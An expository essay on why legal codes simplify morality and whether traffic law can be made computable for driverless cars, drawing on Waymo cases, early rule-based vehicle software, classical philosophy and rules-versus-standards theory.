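# Why legal codes simplify ethics, and whether legal rules can be made computable for autonomous machines

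## Law, morality and what "computable" means

A legal code is an organised collection of written laws on a subject such as road traffic or inheritance. Legislators write it in advance and in general terms, so it leaves out much of what matters morally when a particular person has to act. Courts take some of this into account when they decide cases. For several decades computer scientists and lawyers have also tried to write legal rules as programs, mostly to help officials and lawyers. The task is different when a machine chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. A driverless car has to obey traffic law and a weapon that selects its own targets has to obey the law of war, and in both cases a wrong legal judgement can kill someone.

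Most of the difficulty appears in an example from Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, in which a car comes up behind a truck unloading furniture. The lane has a pavement on one side and a continuous line on the other, and French traffic regulations forbid the car to cross either. It must wait, perhaps for a very long time, and a robotic vehicle of that period would have done so. A human driver would wait a little, check that the opposite lane was empty, then cross the line to pass the truck. Morignot and Nashashibi thought that nobody would blame the driver for this, and that a police officer might even order it.

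Driverless taxis in San Francisco now face the same situation with passengers aboard. Section 21460 of the *California Code, Vehicle Code* (FindLaw) prohibits drivers from going left of double solid yellow lines except to turn left, to make a U-turn or where official signs have shifted the lanes. The *California Driver’s Handbook* (California DMV) adds an exception where signs direct traffic across because one side of the road is closed or blocked. A stopped delivery van fits none of these exceptions, but Waymo's cars cross the line anyway. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, explained that road rules can conflict, since a driver should not cross the double line but should not obstruct traffic either, and that a human stuck behind a delivery truck would go round it.

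Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. The manoeuvre is equally sensible in London and San Francisco, but only the British drafters included an exception for stopped vehicles.

### Who does what in a legal system

Law is the body of rules that a state's institutions make and enforce. Philosophers dispute fuller definitions, but this one is enough for discussing traffic law. A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted in writing, and a legal code gathers the statutes on a subject into one arranged text. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow when they face the same question. Morality is the set of standards by which people judge conduct right or wrong, whether or not any legislature has enacted them.

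Law and morality overlap heavily, as with murder, but differ in marginal cases, as with the driver who crosses the line. *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (Deakin and Markou, 2020) quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that the legal validity of a rule does not settle the moral question of whether anyone ought to obey it.

Precedent matters because the text of a statute is seldom the whole of the law. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Texas, where a driver must stay "as nearly as practical" within a single lane. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court explained that a driver commits no offence by prudently moving over to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. An engineer can use that explanation, but the ruling binds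 only Texas. The paper also points out that very few traffic violations reach an appeal court, so many provisions have no such interpretation. Courts sometimes read the text strictly. A Florida court held that stopping more than twelve inches from the kerb was reason enough for the police to pull a driver over.

Legislators write the statutes but mostly have no part in applying them. Police officers decide whom to stop, and prosecutors decide whom to charge. Lawyers argue for the reading of the law and the version of events that help their side. In a jury trial, the judge decides what the law means and instructs the jury on it. The jury decides what happened and applies the law to those facts to reach a verdict. In cases without a jury, including most traffic cases, a judge decides both the law and the facts.

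Reaching that verdict involves three operations, which people tend to confuse when they discuss automating the law. Finding facts means establishing what happened, such as whether the van was stationary, whether the lines were solid at that point, and whether anything was coming the other way. Interpreting means deciding what the text covers. For example, does a car with two wheels over the line "drive to the left" of it, and does an exception for a road that signs mark as blocked extend to a road blocked by a van? Applying means using the text to conclude from the facts whether the driver broke the law. Application can be the hardest of the three when the law uses a word like "reasonable", because people may agree on every fact and on the word's dictionary meaning but still disagree about whether the driving was reasonable.

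A column in the Bainbridge Review, a local newspaper in Washington State, discusses a similar question of interpretation. A reader asked whether drivers may pass a car that is parallel parking on a road with a double centre line. A Washington law allows drivers to cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, but it does not address no-passing zones. The column explains that a strict literalist might conclude that an obstruction is no excuse for crossing in such a zone, but that this reading would probably defeat the legislators' intent. The answer depends on how much weight a reader gives to the law's words and how much to its purpose, so more facts about the road would not settle it.

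Some writers treat all of this as a single calculation. Deakin and Markou quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who says the legal process can be viewed abstractly as a computation that takes in evidence and laws and produces a decision. They also quote the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that judges would be well on the way to being superseded by programs if they only applied clear rules, made by others, to facts found without bias. Giovanni Sartor and Karl Branting, two researchers in AI and law whom Deakin and Markou place among the sceptics, observed that courts exist for cases in which the facts, the rules or the fit between them are controversial. Difficulty can therefore arise in any of the three operations. Sartor and Branting's remark is about judges, though. Most of what happens on a road never becomes controversial, so a machine that handled only uncontroversial situations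 would still handle most of the traffic.

### Three senses of "computable"

In mathematics, a question is computable if some step-by-step procedure would answer it, however long that took. But for a car to apply a legal rule in traffic, someone must also be able to write down an explicit procedure for the rule, the procedure must finish before the car has to act, and the car must be able to observe the procedure's inputs.

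A machine can break a rule that is explicit and easy to compute if it cannot observe one of the inputs. Checking compliance with "Do not exceed 50 km/h" only requires comparing the car's speed with the limit. The car can measure its own speed, but if a parked lorry hides the sign, or the map is older than last week's roadworks, it may use the wrong limit and break the law.

Some real speed limits depend on an input that is even harder to obtain, namely whether a speed can be proved safe or unsafe. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22351* makes certain Californian limits hold only *prima facie*, meaning until someone proves otherwise. A driver above such a limit can avoid a violation by proving that the speed was safe and reasonable in the conditions at the time, and a driver below it can still be in the wrong if someone clearly proves the opposite. The number therefore partly determines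 who has to prove what in court.

The test behind those proofs is California's basic speed law, which Los Angeles County Public Works' *Speed Limits* lists alongside the fixed speed limits. The law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent", with due regard for weather, visibility, traffic and the surface and width of the road. It gives no formula for turning these factors into a speed. The general duty to drive with reasonable care is even broader and vaguer.

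D'Amato and colleagues note that the makers of a driverless car have to turn vague legal standards into numbers. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model text behind most American traffic codes, requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, but the car needs a specific figure. Suppose an engineer turns "drive with reasonable care" into a formula by defining careless driving as failing to slow down when the expected harm outweighs the delay from slowing down. The formula is explicit and quick to compute, but it needs two inputs that the engineer doesn't have. One is the probability that a child is standing behind a van and about to run out, which no sensor on the car can measure. The other is a rate of exchange between a passenger's delay and a child's injury that a jury would accept, and no jury has yet heard the case.

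A lawyer may object that the formula does not capture what "reasonable care" means. If so, the duty is not computable even with every input available, because no explicit procedure expresses it. The difference matters in practice because better sensors would help with a missing input but not with a wrong formula.

Morignot and Nashashibi's program shows how easily a difficult judgement can be left to the inputs. Its rule for a sensible driver applies when a car has stopped behind another vehicle, the line beside it can physically be crossed, and the lane beyond is clear. The car may then move into that lane, even though the program has marked the move as illegal, if the "driver emotion" input is "Nervous", which stands in for having waited long enough. If the input is "Relaxed", the car stays where it is. The program worked through two such situations together in 389 milliseconds on an ordinary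 computer of the time. A car at 50 km/h travels more than five metres in that interval, so the delay would matter in an emergency, but it doesn't matter for a car stuck behind a truck.

Morignot and Nashashibi explicitly assumed that some other system would turn sensor data into the symbols the rule works on. A separate mechanism would have to keep the list of clear lanes up to date, and another would have to decide when a relaxed driver becomes a nervous one. The two things a careful driver has to judge, whether the lane is clear and whether the wait has been long enough, were therefore inputs to the program.

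A procedure that a machine is running can also be hard to match with any rule. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), researchers tested the driving system Autoware.Universe in 252 runs in which a stopped vehicle partly blocked its lane. The system hit nothing. In 84 runs it passed the vehicle without stopping, once with about 24 centimetres to spare, and in nearly all of the others it stopped some six to eight metres short. The researchers called this behaviour inconsistent, but it was hardly random, since the 84 runs came from 28 test set-ups that each gave the same result three times. The tests measured safety and don't establish whether the passes were lawful. To compare the system's policy on stopped vehicles with a statute, a lawyer would first have to work out what the policy was.

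Speed of calculation is probably the least lasting of the obstacles, since faster chips will reduce it, though they won't help a car detect a hidden child. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, judged that legal reasoning aboard the car would require too much computing for split-second decisions. They preferred to leave the legal analysis to the engineers who design the car, who have more time. Prakken, in the 2016 position paper *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, had already identified the weakness of checking everything beforehand, because the more autonomous a system is, the less its designers can predict what it will meet.

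### Judging conduct and choosing it

In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo car make a U-turn in front of a sign prohibiting it. Bindley reports that they pulled it over but found nobody to ticket, and a Waymo operator apologised through a speaker. State rules effective 1 July 2026 fill that gap. An officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, and the motor vehicle department reviews the incident and investigates where necessary (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026).

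Officials who do this are judging conduct after the fact, so they can ask for records and take a week to decide. The car had to choose its conduct in seconds, without knowing how things would turn out. Both tasks involve applying traffic law to a U-turn, but a machine good at one would not necessarily be good at the other.

Prakken's paper is largely about why legal rules might not be computable for autonomous machines. Traditional legal software helps a person decide about somebody else's past behaviour, or about an application or contract with no immediate deadline. An autonomous system has to assess its own next action, often with no human able to check or override it. It also has aims besides obeying the law, such as reaching a destination. In other respects, Prakken thinks the machine has it easier. Most of its cases are mundane, it does not have to justify itself as a judge does, and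 it faces no problems of evidence in the legal sense. It still faces uncertainty about the facts, however. A car doesn't have to weigh conflicting testimony, but its sensors may miss a cyclist, while a court can at least find out afterwards whether one was there.

A court can also dismiss a case or wait for more evidence. A car on the road has no such neutral option, because waiting is itself an action. Prakken recalls a Google car that California police stopped for driving too slowly. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit for safety, and the car was driving at 24 mph with a queue behind it. The relevant law prohibits driving so slowly as to block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety. A judge can take time to decide whether it was necessary, but the car has to make that judgment while driving, and the speed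 cap did not remove the need for it.

For this reason, a machine's success at judging cases is weak evidence that it can choose how to act. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Deakin and Markou also discuss, proposed accepting an AI judge if it reliably writes opinions that people find sound. A system could pass that test and still be of little use in a car, because the test would give it written facts that other people had already gathered and judged relevant.

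In McLachlan and colleagues' account, detailed technical rules governed how manufacturers built the brakes in older cars, while a separate and much vaguer duty of care governed when drivers used them. Manufacturers therefore never had to know when braking was reasonable. In a car with no driver, the system the manufacturer builds has to make that decision.

The blocked street raises two questions. Why do legal codes leave out so much of what people think matters that a sensible act can be illegal? And can anyone make legal rules computable, in all three senses, for a machine that must choose its own actions when a mistake may kill someone?

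## Why legal codes say less than morality

A driver who crosses a solid line to pass a stopped van may break the law in San Francisco, although few people would call the act wrong. One could blame the drafters, since their British counterparts thought of the exception. But according to an old argument, even excellent drafters could not write a code that agreed with morality in every case. It goes roughly like this:

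1. Whether an act is right or wrong can depend on any feature of the situation.
2. Legislators have to write a code before the situations arise, in general terms, and for everyone.
3. A court can act only on facts that somebody can prove, at a cost that the parties and the state can bear.
4. The people whom the code binds disagree about morality, but they all have to live under it.
5. Legislators therefore pick out a few features and attach legal consequences to those.
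6. Sometimes a feature they left out matters morally, and then the code gives the wrong answer.

The minimum driving age is a simple example. British law generally lets people drive a car at seventeen. Morally, it matters whether a particular person would drive safely, and some sixteen-year-olds would drive more safely than some adults. But an examiner cannot easily prove maturity, and parents would dispute the decision, whereas age can be checked quickly on a birth certificate. Legislators could vote for the limit without believing that people become careful drivers when they turn seventeen.

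### Rules made in advance

The complaint that general rules fail in particular cases goes back at least to Plato's *Statesman* (also known as the *Politicus*). Its main speaker, a visitor from Elea, argues that the best government would be rule by a wise man rather than by law, because people and their actions differ too much, and human affairs change too often, for any simple rule to be best for everyone. He compares the law to an obstinate, ignorant tyrant who allows no questions, even when circumstances suddenly change and something better than his order becomes possible.

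The visitor says laws are still needed because nobody could sit beside each citizen for life and tell him what to do. He compares the lawmaker to a trainer who gives a whole class of athletes the same exercises because he can't work out what would suit each body. He also compares laws to the written instructions a doctor leaves when he goes abroad. If the doctor came home early and found that another treatment would now work better, it would be ridiculous for him to insist on what he had written.

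Plato nonetheless opposed letting people ignore the law whenever they think they know better. Later in the *Statesman*, the visitor admits that cities do not produce rulers of the required wisdom the way a hive produces its ruler, so the second-best course is to forbid any violation of the written laws. He recognises that this does harm. If an assembly voted on rules for medicine and navigation, and prosecutors charged anyone who looked into these subjects further, both arts would be ruined. But laws at least draw on long experience, and an official who set them aside for money or as a favour to a friend would do even more harm.

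Plato therefore defends rigid law on the grounds that lawmakers cannot be present everywhere and hardly anyone is wise enough to do without laws. Putting a computer in every car would partly solve the first problem, but the computer might still lack the judgement to depart from the rules.

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that all law is general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct. The legislator then writes a law that is right in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither the legislator nor the law for this, because the difficulty lies in human action itself. When the law gets a case wrong, he says, we should correct it by asking what the legislator would have said if present. He calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which was soft enough to bend to the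 shape of a stone.

Translators differ over how the legislator errs. In one version he errs "by oversimplicity", and in another, under the chapter title *Of equity*, he errs "through speaking without qualification". The second wording suggests that adding the missing qualification would fix the law. Britain's rule on solid lines shows that this can work. Aristotle thought it would not always work, because some matters are too indefinite for any law and need a decree fitted to the occasion.

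Thomas Aquinas argues in *The Force of Human Law*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, that no legislator can think of every case, and that even one who could should not write them all down, because the result would be confusing. He also points out that rules are useful only because one rule covers many acts, so there would be no point in having rules if every act needed its own.

Aquinas accepts that such rules will sometimes do harm. His example is a besieged city whose law keeps the gates shut. If the enemy is chasing citizens on whom the city's defence depends, the guards should open the gates to them, against the letter of the law, because the lawmaker wanted to save the city. Aquinas allows this only when the harm is obvious and the danger too sudden for anyone to consult the ruler. Anyone in doubt should follow the letter of the law or ask. He was evidently worried about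 subjects' mistakes as well as flaws in the law, and a guard who opens the gates to the wrong people could lose the city.

### Wrongs that the law leaves alone

General wording explains why laws give the wrong result in some cases they cover, but not why no law forbids most ingratitude or coldness to a lonely neighbour. Aquinas argues that human law is made for the mass of people, most of whom are far from perfect in virtue. It should therefore prohibit only the more serious vices, which most people can avoid, and especially those that harm others and would make society impossible if allowed, such as murder and theft. He thought that if legislators demanded full virtue at once, people would come to despise the law and behave worse than before.

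American Prohibition is a fair modern test of that prediction. From 1920 to 1933 the constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drink. Many people went on drinking, and criminal gangs supplied them. Prohibition also counts against a simple reading of the fourth step above. Americans disagreed sharply about alcohol, but one side had enough votes, for a time, to put its contested moral view into law.

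In 1878 the legal theorist Georg Jellinek described law as the "ethical minimum" of a society, meaning roughly the moral norms people must observe for their society to survive. The idea is close to Aquinas's, without the theology. Jens Kersten, in his introduction to Jellinek's *System der subjektiven öffentlichen Rechte*, recounts that Jellinek submitted the book containing the phrase to qualify as a lecturer, and Vienna's law faculty rejected it. Kersten finds nothing to justify the decision and places it in the context of the antisemitism that hindered Jellinek's career in Vienna. The rejected book later influenced criminology, legal philosophy and the sociologist Émile Durkheim.

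The phrase only partly describes actual legal codes. It fits laws against murder and theft well, but Florida bans parking thirteen inches from the kerb, though society would survive without that rule. Legislators in different countries also draw the minimum in different places without their societies collapsing.

The law can also disregard morally important facts that a court could establish. Aquinas observes that a law may command a just or brave act but cannot command people to act from a settled character, as a just or brave person would. Someone who pays his debts only because he fears the bailiffs has still complied. Courts do consider intention, as when they distinguish murder from an accident. But Pagallo, in *Even Angels Need the Rules* (2016), points to strict liability, under which people must pay for certain harms whatever they intended and however careful they were. Owners are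 often liable in this way for their animals. According to Pagallo, the economic reason for such rules is to discourage dangerous activities. Under such a rule, a robot's owner would have to pay for harm it caused even if the robot's intentions were always good. Legislators have deliberately made innocence irrelevant in these cases, so better evidence of it would not change the outcome.

### What a usable code has to be like

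In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller sets out what a system of rules needs if people are to follow it. He imagines a king, Rex, who is unable to write general rules and decides to judge each dispute as it comes. His subjects can find no pattern in the judgments, so they don't know how to behave. Even if Rex were as wise as Plato's ruler and judged every case correctly, his subjects would have the same problem unless they were wise enough to predict his judgments.

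Rex then fails in seven other ways, and Fuller derives eight requirements from his failures. There must be general rules, and officials must publish them. The rules must apply to future conduct and be understandable. They must not contradict one another, require the impossible or change too often. Officials must also apply the rules as published.

Several of these force legislators to simplify. A general rule names a type of act, so it ignores most differences between acts of that type. A rule for future conduct cannot take account of a case that nobody has seen yet. Publication and clarity limit how many exceptions drafters can add, because an ordinary driver has to remember the result. If the rules have to stay fairly stable, legislators can't amend them after every awkward case. The requirement that officials apply the rules as published also limits legislators to rules whose violation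 can be proved. If a statute fined drivers for "inconsiderate thoughts about cyclists", police officers would have to guess what drivers were thinking, and what they enforced would soon have little to do with the statute.

The other two matter less here. The ban on impossible demands reduces how much a code requires of people, much as Aquinas wanted, but it doesn't make the wording coarser. A code of any length can be consistent, though a longer one is harder to keep that way. Waymo's trouble with the double line shows that even two rules can conflict.

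Fuller had human readers in mind. A car could store ten thousand exceptions to the rule about solid lines and receive new ones overnight, so a code written only for machines could be much longer and change more often. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because pedestrians and other drivers still have to predict what the car will do, and a court may have to decide afterwards whether it complied. A longer list also would not help with situations its drafters had not imagined.

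A statute can also be clear without using numbers everywhere. Fuller thought that drafters could sometimes be clearest by borrowing the common-sense standards people already use. A statute that does this can cover more of morality than its few words describe, provided that someone is available to apply the standard.

### The drowning stranger

A man walking past a pond sees a stranger drowning. He could throw the lifebelt beside him without risk to himself, but he walks on. Almost everyone would say he did something terribly wrong. But under the common law, the largely judge-made system that England passed on to the United States and many other countries, he has generally broken no law.

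American courts have generally found no legal duty to rescue a stranger, even when failing to help would be plainly immoral. In *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing*, a case from the 1890s, New Hampshire's highest court imagined a man who could easily lift a two-year-old off a railway track and does not. The court said he might justly be called a moral monster but would owe no damages. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man drowned after jumping into a deep trench of water, allegedly because the owner of the site taunted him into it. The owner did not help him out, and Pennsylvania's supreme court held that he had no legal duty to do so. The exceptions include parents, lifeguards and people who caused the danger. A few states also have statutes on the subject. Vermont's requires people to give reasonable help to someone in grave danger, with a maximum fine of $100 for failing to do so.

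German law does impose a general duty to help. Section 323c of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who fails to give necessary help in an accident, common danger or emergency when it can reasonably be expected of them in the circumstances. Help can reasonably be expected in particular when they could give it without substantial danger to themselves and without neglecting other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison.

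Common-law judges and legislators have mostly chosen not to impose a duty to rescue, because of concerns about liberty and about where the duty would end. Their position is a popular example of how law falls short of morality, but it isn't a good example of forced simplification. German legislators also had to write in advance and in general terms, and German prosecutors also have to prove their cases, yet section 323c imposes a duty to rescue.

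Thomas Macaulay gave the best-known version of the second reason when he and his fellow commissioners drafted a penal code for India in the 1830s. He agreed that a rich man who lets a beggar starve at his feet may be worse than many criminals, but he could not see where to draw the line once the law punished the rich man. He asked whether a surgeon in Calcutta would be a murderer for refusing to travel hundreds of miles to Meerut to perform a life-saving operation that no one else in India could perform. Section 323c does not draw a precise line. Its phrase about what one can reasonably expect leaves a judge to distinguish the man with the lifebelt from the surgeon. This seems a sufficient answer to Macaulay for easy rescues, although it moves the difficulty from the legislator to the court.

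### The broken promise

Promises fit the simplification argument much better. In 1821 a young man named Levi Wyman fell ill on his way back from a sea voyage, and a stranger, Daniel Mills, cared for him for about two weeks. Levi's father then wrote to Mills and promised to pay his expenses, but later refused. Mills sued in Massachusetts and lost. An ordinary promise was enforceable only if the other side gave something in exchange for it, which lawyers call consideration. Mills had cared for Levi before the father promised anything, and the father was not legally responsible for his adult son.

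In *Mills v. Wyman* (1825), Chief Justice Isaac Parker acknowledged that the father had behaved badly in breaking his promise. He explained that general rules made to protect honest people from their thoughtless promises will sometimes also protect less honest people who are bound in conscience to pay. He called this an inherent defect of all human legislation. Aristotle's explanation is almost the same, but Parker did not correct the law for the case in front of him.

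The cost of enforcement is another reason legal codes say less than morality. In *Balfour v. Balfour* (1919), a husband working in Ceylon had promised his wife in England £30 a month, and she sued for the money after the marriage broke down. England's Court of Appeal held that the couple had no legally binding contract. Lord Justice Atkin remarked that the country would need a hundred times as many small courts if spouses could sue over such arrangements. He also thought that courts had no place in these matters, so expense alone doesn't explain the decision.

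A friend judging either promise would ask whether the other person had come to depend on the money, whether the promisor could still afford it, and whether he had thought the promise through or made it just to end an argument. American courts now consider some of these questions, and may enforce a promise that lacks consideration if someone reasonably relied on it and injustice would otherwise follow. The law of promises is still simpler than the ethics, but judges have shown that they can reduce the difference when they think it is worth the extra trouble.

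### Where law goes beyond morality

Much of the law settles questions that morality leaves open, rather than restating part of morality. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. No moral argument favours either side, but once the law has chosen one, driving on the other is dangerous and therefore wrong. Aquinas takes the same point from Aristotle, using the example of a prisoner's ransom, where the sum matters only once the law has fixed it.

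Pagallo concludes from this sort of case that even angels would need law, reversing Kant's claim that a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent enough. Pagallo argues that perfectly moral agents would still need rules to coordinate, along with rules for making and changing those rules. Baumgarten (1922), in *Rechtsphilosophie*, had made a similar case about human beings. In many areas of life, he wrote, anarchy would be intolerable even among sensible and well-meaning people, so somebody has to draw up a common plan, which we call law. He adds that people have a moral duty to respect it. If he is right, a driverless car with flawless ethics but no knowledge of traffic law would be dangerous at a roundabout.

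Law can also be more detailed than ethics. Under British value added tax, a gingerbread man decorated with chocolate is taxed at the standard rate unless the chocolate is no more than a couple of dots for eyes. This distinction doesn't follow from any moral theory. The rule has some moral concern behind it, perhaps that basic food should be cheap, but the detail comes from having to draw a line between food and luxuries and defend it against manufacturers.

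Statutes can also be plainly immoral. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 threatened anyone who sheltered an escaped slave with six months in prison and a fine of $1,000. It punished the rescuer, which goes further than the common law's permission to ignore the drowning stranger. One could reply with Aquinas that laws imposing unjust burdens are outrages rather than laws. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, defends the opposite view, which he traces to the English reformers Jeremy Bentham and John Austin. Unless a constitution or statute provides otherwise, a rule does not stop being law because it is immoral, and a rule does not become law just because it would be a good one. This is the core of legal positivism, the view that whether something is law depends on social facts and not on its merit. Bentham and Austin agreed that many legal rules mirror moral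 ones, but they wanted people to keep the two apart so that they could recognise and criticise bad laws.

*Rethinking Radbruch’s Laws That Are Not Right and Right Above the Laws* recounts that the German jurist Gustav Radbruch was also a positivist until the Nazi period changed his mind. He came to believe that judges should refuse to treat an intolerably unjust statute as valid law. Even on his view, many moderately unjust statutes remain in force. An engineer who programs a machine to follow the law cannot assume that the worst laws have already been removed.

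### Does morality itself consist of rules?

The argument's opening claim, that any feature of a case might matter morally, is also open to dispute. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a strong version of it in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), arguing that a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. The pleasure an act gives someone is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. If Dancy is right, no finite list of features could reproduce morality, and every code must fall short of it.

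Other philosophers think that morality does have general principles. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed a handful of basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. His list looks more like a code, but he gave no formula for deciding which duty prevails when two conflict, and left that to judgement in the particular case. Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) gofurther, arguing that an act is right if it conforms to the set of rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone had absorbed them. Since people have to learn these rules, and learning takes time and effort, the rules cannot be very complicated. On Hooker's theory, morality is subject to some of the same pressures that simplify law.

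The simplification argument assumes only that some morally important features are ones that legislators could not foresee or courts could not prove. This is a weaker claim than Dancy's, and Hooker could accept it. A conscientious person knows without witnesses whether she made a promise in earnest. Even if morality were a list of rules, some of them could depend on facts like this, and a court could not enforce those rules reliably.

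Legislators therefore do simplify ethics when they try to enforce a moral concern, such as keeping promises or not endangering other people on the road. The law they produce is a rougher version of that concern, mostly for reasons that would apply to any legislature. "Simplification" is a poor description of the common law's silence on rescue, which is largely a choice, and it does not describe the rule about which side of the road to drive on, the gingerbread man rule or the Fugitive Slave Act at all. A car that applied its traffic code perfectly would gain conventions that it could never have worked out from ethics, but it would also wait behind the van. How rough the legal version has to be depends partly on whether drafters fix the answer themselves, as with the driving age, or use words like those in section 323c and leave a court to work it out.

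## Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules, whose content legislators fix before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a judge largely settles afterwards. The minimum driving age is a rule, and section 323c is a standard. Traffic law includes both rules, such as "no faster than 50 km/h", and standards, such as "drive with reasonable care". Some laws, such as California's *prima facie* speed limits, fall in between.

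### Why a rule binds when it serves no purpose

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), a leading account of rules, the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer says that every rule has a purpose behind it, which he calls its justification. An urban speed limit, for example, exists to prevent dangerous driving. Legislators forbid something that usually goes with danger and is easy to check, such as driving above 50 km/h, rather than simply writing "do not drive dangerously". The rule is therefore a generalisation, and like most generalisations it is sometimes wrong.

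A speed limit prohibits some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving. It is over-inclusive because a sober, skilled driver doing 58 on a dry, empty, well-lit road at five in the morning breaks the limit but endangers nobody. It is also under-inclusive because a driver doing 45 past a school in thick fog is dangerous but keeps to the limit. Changing the number does not help much. A limit of 40 would prohibit the 45 mph driver's speed in the fog, but also the speeds of many more harmless drivers. A limit of 60 would allow the early-morning driver's speed, but also those of a number of dangerous drivers.

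Schauer's main point is that if the early-morning driver may ignore the limit whenever doing so is harmless, the limit has no force of its own and is only a rule of thumb, a reminder that speeds above 50 are often dangerous. A real rule gives her a reason to slow down even when slowing down achieves nothing. Schauer calls such a generalisation entrenched. He thinks a strong enough reason can still override it, and a driver taking a dying passenger to hospital may have one, but the mere fact that the rule's purpose is not at stake is not enough.

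Schauer accepts that rules produce some stupid decisions. He defends rules partly because they make conduct predictable and save people from thinking every case through, but mainly because they allocate power. A rule-maker who doesn't trust a group of people to decide well can use a rule to take the decision away from all of them, including those who would decide well.

### When a rule is worth its cost

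Schauer's account explains what rules do, but it doesn't tell legislators when to write one. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated this as a question about costs. His analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. Somebody has to work out what the law requires in a given kind of situation. With a rule, legislators do this in advance. With a standard, they leave it until later.
2. A rule therefore usually costs more to make, because legislators have to gather the information and settle the answer before anyone acts.
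3. A standard usually costs more to use. People have to predict what a court will decide, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and the court then has to decide it.
4. Legislators pay the cost of making a law once, but people and courts pay the cost of using it every time. The more often a situation arises, the stronger the case for a rule.
5. If people can find out what a rule requires more cheaply, they are also more likely to do it. A standard may have ideal content once a court has spoken, but that is too late to guide the person whom the court is judging.

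To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a rule costs $500,000 to make and $10 per use, while a standard costs $100,000 to make and $60 per use. The rule costs $400,000 more at the start but saves $50 per use, so the total costs are equal after 8,000 uses.

| Number of uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $510,000 | $160,000 |
| 8,000 | $580,000 | $580,000 |
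| 1,000,000 | $10,500,000 | $60,100,000 |

Kaplow separates this choice from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can have two hundred clauses, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at only one or two facts, although people often describe rules as crude and standards as sensitive. The speed limit is over-inclusive because it depends only on speed. A rule that also took account of fog, darkness and schools would be less over-inclusive, but it would take more work to write and be harder for drivers to remember.

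A fleet of driverless cars may meet the same situation, such as a van blocking the lane, millions of times. On the figures above, the rule would be far cheaper if somebody had to pay the $60 each time. But a company with ten thousand cars can ask its lawyers once what reasonable care requires beside a stopped van, and load the answer into every car. Courts would still have to decide the disputes, but the company's own cost per use would be close to that of a rule. Frequency is therefore a good reason to expect that someone will write a rule, but a weaker reason for legislators to replace vague driving duties with precise ones before the fleets grow. If companies write the rules themselves, each will be guessing what a jury would say, and two of them may guess differently about the same street.

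The table also leaves out the harm a bad rule does. Suppose the rule is cruder than the standard and leads to one more death in every 100,000 uses, and officials value preventing a death at $6 million. That adds $60 to the average cost of using the rule, which more than cancels its $50 advantage. The standard is then cheaper at any number of uses, and the savings grow with each additional car. A fleet running one program would also repeat the same mistake wherever the situation arose, whereas human drivers misjudge a situation in different ways.

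*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, a later economics paper, adds a reason to begin with a standard when a regulator does not know how much it costs firms to be careful. Under a standard, the regulator can watch what firms do, infer their costs and then set a more suitable requirement. Firms that guessed wrong have to pay to adjust, so standards are more attractive where adjustment is cheap. Changing a car's software often costs less than rebuilding its brakes, although the company still has to test the change. This would favour starting with vague duties and making them precise once regulators have seen how the cars behave.

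Rules and standards also differ in how people respond when a state does not enforce them. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) points out that people can tell fairly easily when a state is not enforcing a rule, and can then break it to some extent without being punished. When a state fails to enforce a standard, people find it harder to tell why nothing happened, and some may keep complying out of caution. If police never stop anyone doing 55 in a 50 zone, drivers soon learn that they can drive at 55 without being stopped, and a company with cars on every street would probably learn this sooner.

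### The gap between lawmaker and driver

A lawmaker and a driver can both reason well and still reach opposite conclusions about the same act. The American legal philosopher Larry Alexander described this problem in his 1991 essay "The Gap".

Suppose a hundred drivers stop behind obstructions on a road with a solid centre line, and each feels sure it is safe to pull out. Ninety-eight are right and would save a few minutes by crossing the line, but the other two would hit an oncoming lorry. The lawmaker cannot tell in advance which two. If the collisions would do more harm than the waiting, she should forbid all hundred to cross and intend that they all obey. But one of the ninety-eight is at the top of a rise and can see half a mile of empty road. Other people's misjudgments do not make this driver's crossing dangerous, and everything the lawmaker cares about, including safety, gives the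 driver reason to cross.

One reply is that the two who are wrong feel just as sure. The driver should therefore trust her confidence less, and probably wait if she has no better evidence than the others. This narrows the gap but does not close it for drivers who really can see further than the rest.

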